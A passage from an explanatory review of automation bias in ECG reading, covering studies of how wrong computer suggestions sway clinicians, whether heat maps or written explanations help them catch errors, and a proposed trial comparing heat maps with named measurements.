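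The fellows agreed with nearly 90% of the correct single suggestions. Cardiology fellows also agreed with 31% of the wrong ones and the other fellows with 42%, though this difference could be due to chance. Some fellows would have made the same mistakes unaided, so these rates overstate the bias. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018), a further analysis of the 9,000 readings, reports that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. In an earlier experiment in which 30 residents read 23 ECGs, wrong computer diagnoses also significantly influenced them.

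The fellows had the whole trace on paper and no time limit, so they already had the evidence to reject many of the wrong suggestions. The researchers had removed the printed intervals, but the fellows could still have measured a QRS complex by hand. Doctors who can check a diagnosis therefore won't necessarily do so. Printed measurements might have prompted more checking, or they might have made a wrong diagnosis seem better supported.

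Doctors' doubts are also a poor guide to when they should check. The fellows' confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy, and wrong suggestions weakened the correlation further. Novotny and colleagues recommend showing several possible diagnoses, because the fellows did better with four suggestions than with none. But one of the four was always correct, and the fellows had already read every ECG twice.

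A wrong computer reading can affect treatment even when the doctor's diagnosis stays the same. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009), residents interpreted a single ECG with or without a wrong computer reading. The reading had no effect on their interpretation, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Experiments that record only diagnoses will not detect this kind of harm.

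Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect of experience is less clear in ordinary ECG practice. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) found that physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings of 159,630 ECGs. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with over 36 years changed 28%. These figures don't show how many of the changes were corrections.

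### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Computer readings also help doctors. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), 892 doctors, nurses, students and other health workers read 30 ECGs, then read them again with a computer report. Accuracy rose by 15.1%, and each reading took 52 seconds less. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the report always came with the second reading.

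An explanation can raise overall accuracy while making doctors worse at catching errors. Let p be the share of the classifier's outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that doctors accept, and r the share of wrong outputs that they reject. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the doctors' accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose that a persuasive explanation makes doctors more willing to accept every output, whether right or wrong. The figures below are invented.

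| What doctors see | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Accuracy if 80% of outputs are right | Accuracy if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 90% | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| Output and explanation | 97% | 45% | 87% | 71% |

The explanation improves doctors' accuracy when the classifier is right 80% of the time, but they follow 11 wrong outputs per 100 ECGs instead of 8. The same explanation lowers their accuracy when the classifier is right half the time. A study that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether an explanation helped doctors find errors.

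The error rate also affects how well experiments apply to practice, because doctors who rarely see a wrong output may be less alert to one. Half of the single suggestions in the Czech experiment were wrong. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) found errors in about 39% of automatic readings, but the rate depends heavily on the patients and on what counts as an error.

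### What doctors make of heat maps

Few researchers have asked doctors to judge explanations of ECG classifiers. According to *ECG-XPLAIM* (2025), a review of explainable AI in cardiology found that only 11% of studies involved clinicians in evaluating the explanations.

In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict a patient's sex from the ECG. It was correct for 74% of test recordings. Two physicians with experience in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology then examined its Grad-CAM maps. Neither found a waveform feature that the maps consistently highlighted. The maps usually marked different parts of successive QRS complexes, which made no sense to physicians used to reading one complex at a time. The physicians concluded that the maps were not clinically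 useful, and their confidence in the network fell.

Predicting sex is a reasonable test of whether heat maps can teach doctors something new, because doctors don't know how to tell a patient's sex from an ECG. An earlier study using the same kind of map had pointed to the downward slope of the R wave, but these maps did not consistently highlight it. The task can't show whether heat maps help doctors catch wrong diagnoses, because the physicians had no criteria to compare the maps with, and the researchers made maps only for ECGs that the network had classified correctly. The result also comes from two people and one method, which has done badly in tests of faithfulness.

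*Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) studied a more relevant task, detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Three clinicians judged 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain and then saw a saliency map for each. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the maps' helpfulness at 0.66 and their own confidence in the network's predictions at 1.71. They noticed that the maps often emphasized leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. The clinicians didn't make a second diagnosis after seeing the maps, so the study can't show whether the maps would have changed any decisions.

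### Explanations in words

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, tested written explanations on 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Italy. Each read 20 ECGs with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the other saw the advice from the start. Both groups then read an explanation and could change their answer. The readers believed the system had produced the explanations, but a cardiologist had written them and had made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

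The advice helped, but the explanations could have no effect or even do harm, which Cabitza and colleagues call a "white-box paradox". They found the same in a second experiment, where radiologists saw Grad-CAM maps of knee scans. The faulty explanations may account for some of the harm in the ECG experiment. Readers also saw every explanation after committing to an answer, which may have been too late to change their minds.

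When readers record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can measure automation bias by counting those who switch from a right answer to a wrong one. However, readers who saw the advice first were more accurate overall. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza et al., 2025) compared ways of using AI advice in four medical settings. For ECGs, showing the advice alongside the case worked best, with 82% accuracy. In the other three settings, the best method hid the advice from the first reader and called in a second reader whenever the AI disagreed with the first. How a hospital uses AI advice may therefore matter as much as the explanation that comes with it.

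The evidence for explanations based on named ECG features is weaker still. Khalid and colleagues showed 12 cardiologists the written reports that their system produces from SHAP values, and 11 said the reports increased their trust. The system's developers ran the survey, and it measured opinions. A more useful test would have included wrong outputs and checked whether the cardiologists trusted those less.

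### Stated trust and correct decisions

Clinicians can say they distrust a computer's advice and still rely on it. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* said they did not trust current ECG software, and one recalled learning "to ignore the automated rule". *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians expressed similar skepticism but still relied on the computer's advice.

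Trust can also accompany overreliance. In *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a questionnaire study of 44 ECG readers, those who trusted the system more tended to rate its explanations higher and to defer to it more. This is a reason not to treat higher trust as a success in itself, though the correlation doesn't show that better explanations cause readers to defer.

The largest body of evidence comes from medical imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

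| Outcome | Studies | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually increased trust, but the few studies that tested whether they protect clinicians against wrong outputs had mixed results. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both studies with a positive result used designs meant to make clinicians stop and think, such as presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses. About two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

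Many of the improvements in diagnostic decisions may come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. When another team deployed an AI system with Grad-CAM maps in an emergency department, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

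Some indirect evidence supports named features over heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations based on concepts or examples improved decisions in several studies, while the effect of attribution maps was less clear. However, only six of the 51 studies used concepts, and a concept in a scan may be harder to measure again than a QRS duration.

### A trial that would compare the two

No published study seems to have compared doctors' decisions when they see the same ECG classifier outputs alone, with a heat map and with named measurements. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) describes the effect of ECG explanations on clinical decisions as largely unexplored. It proposes randomized studies that compare AI predictions alone with predictions plus explanations, and that record how often doctors override the AI's errors. Adding a group that sees named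 measurements would directly test whether verifiable features improve doctors' decisions.

In such a trial, each doctor would read each ECG once, in a randomly chosen version. The version with measurements would list the few values that mattered most to the output and mark their fiducial points on the trace. Because the heat map would explain a network and the measurements would explain a feature-based classifier, the researchers would need ECGs on which both models gave the same output. Otherwise, doctors' decisions might differ because the models gave different diagnoses, not because the explanations differed.

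The wrong outputs should include some caused by a bad measurement and some where the measurements are right but the diagnosis is wrong. Named measurements will probably help most with the first kind, because a doctor can see that a line marking the end of a T wave is in the wrong place. When the measurements are right, checking them might make a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The researchers should report separately how often doctors accept right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones, and should ask what treatment the doctors would choose.

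The trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies of ECG heat maps, which had two and three reviewers. If named measurements raised the share of wrong outputs that doctors reject from 60% to 70%, the trial would need about 350 readings of wrong outputs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to a standard formula. If each doctor saw six wrong outputs in each version, that would take about 60 doctors, or more if some ECGs were much harder than others.

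### Bedside use and later audit

Verifiable features might be useful to auditors even if such a trial found no benefit at the bedside. A doctor in a busy clinic may have a minute for an ECG and no particular reason to doubt the classifier's output. An auditor has more time, measuring tools and often a second reader, and can trace a wrong result to a measurement or a model weight.

In the Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a later review found that the software had wrongly diagnosed one of these two rhythms in 89 of 988 patients. Primary care physicians had failed to correct the error in 36 of them, and 12 received anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) they should not have had. Patients often take these drugs for years, so a review within days could have prevented most of the unnecessary treatment, but it would come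 too late for many patients with a missed heart attack.

This is stronger evidence for keeping the recording than for using verifiable features. Reviewers can recognize atrial fibrillation on the trace, so they could have found the same errors if a neural network had made the diagnoses. Verifiable features would help them work out why the software was wrong and correct it for later patients. The features would also help with outputs that nobody can confirm from the trace, such as a low ejection fraction, because an auditor could at least check the measurements behind them. But researchers have not tested whether hospitals correct more faults when auditing feature-based classifiers than when auditing networks.

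Automation bias is another reason to audit undisputed results as well as disputed ones, because doctors in Sweden did not dispute any of the 36 uncorrected diagnoses.
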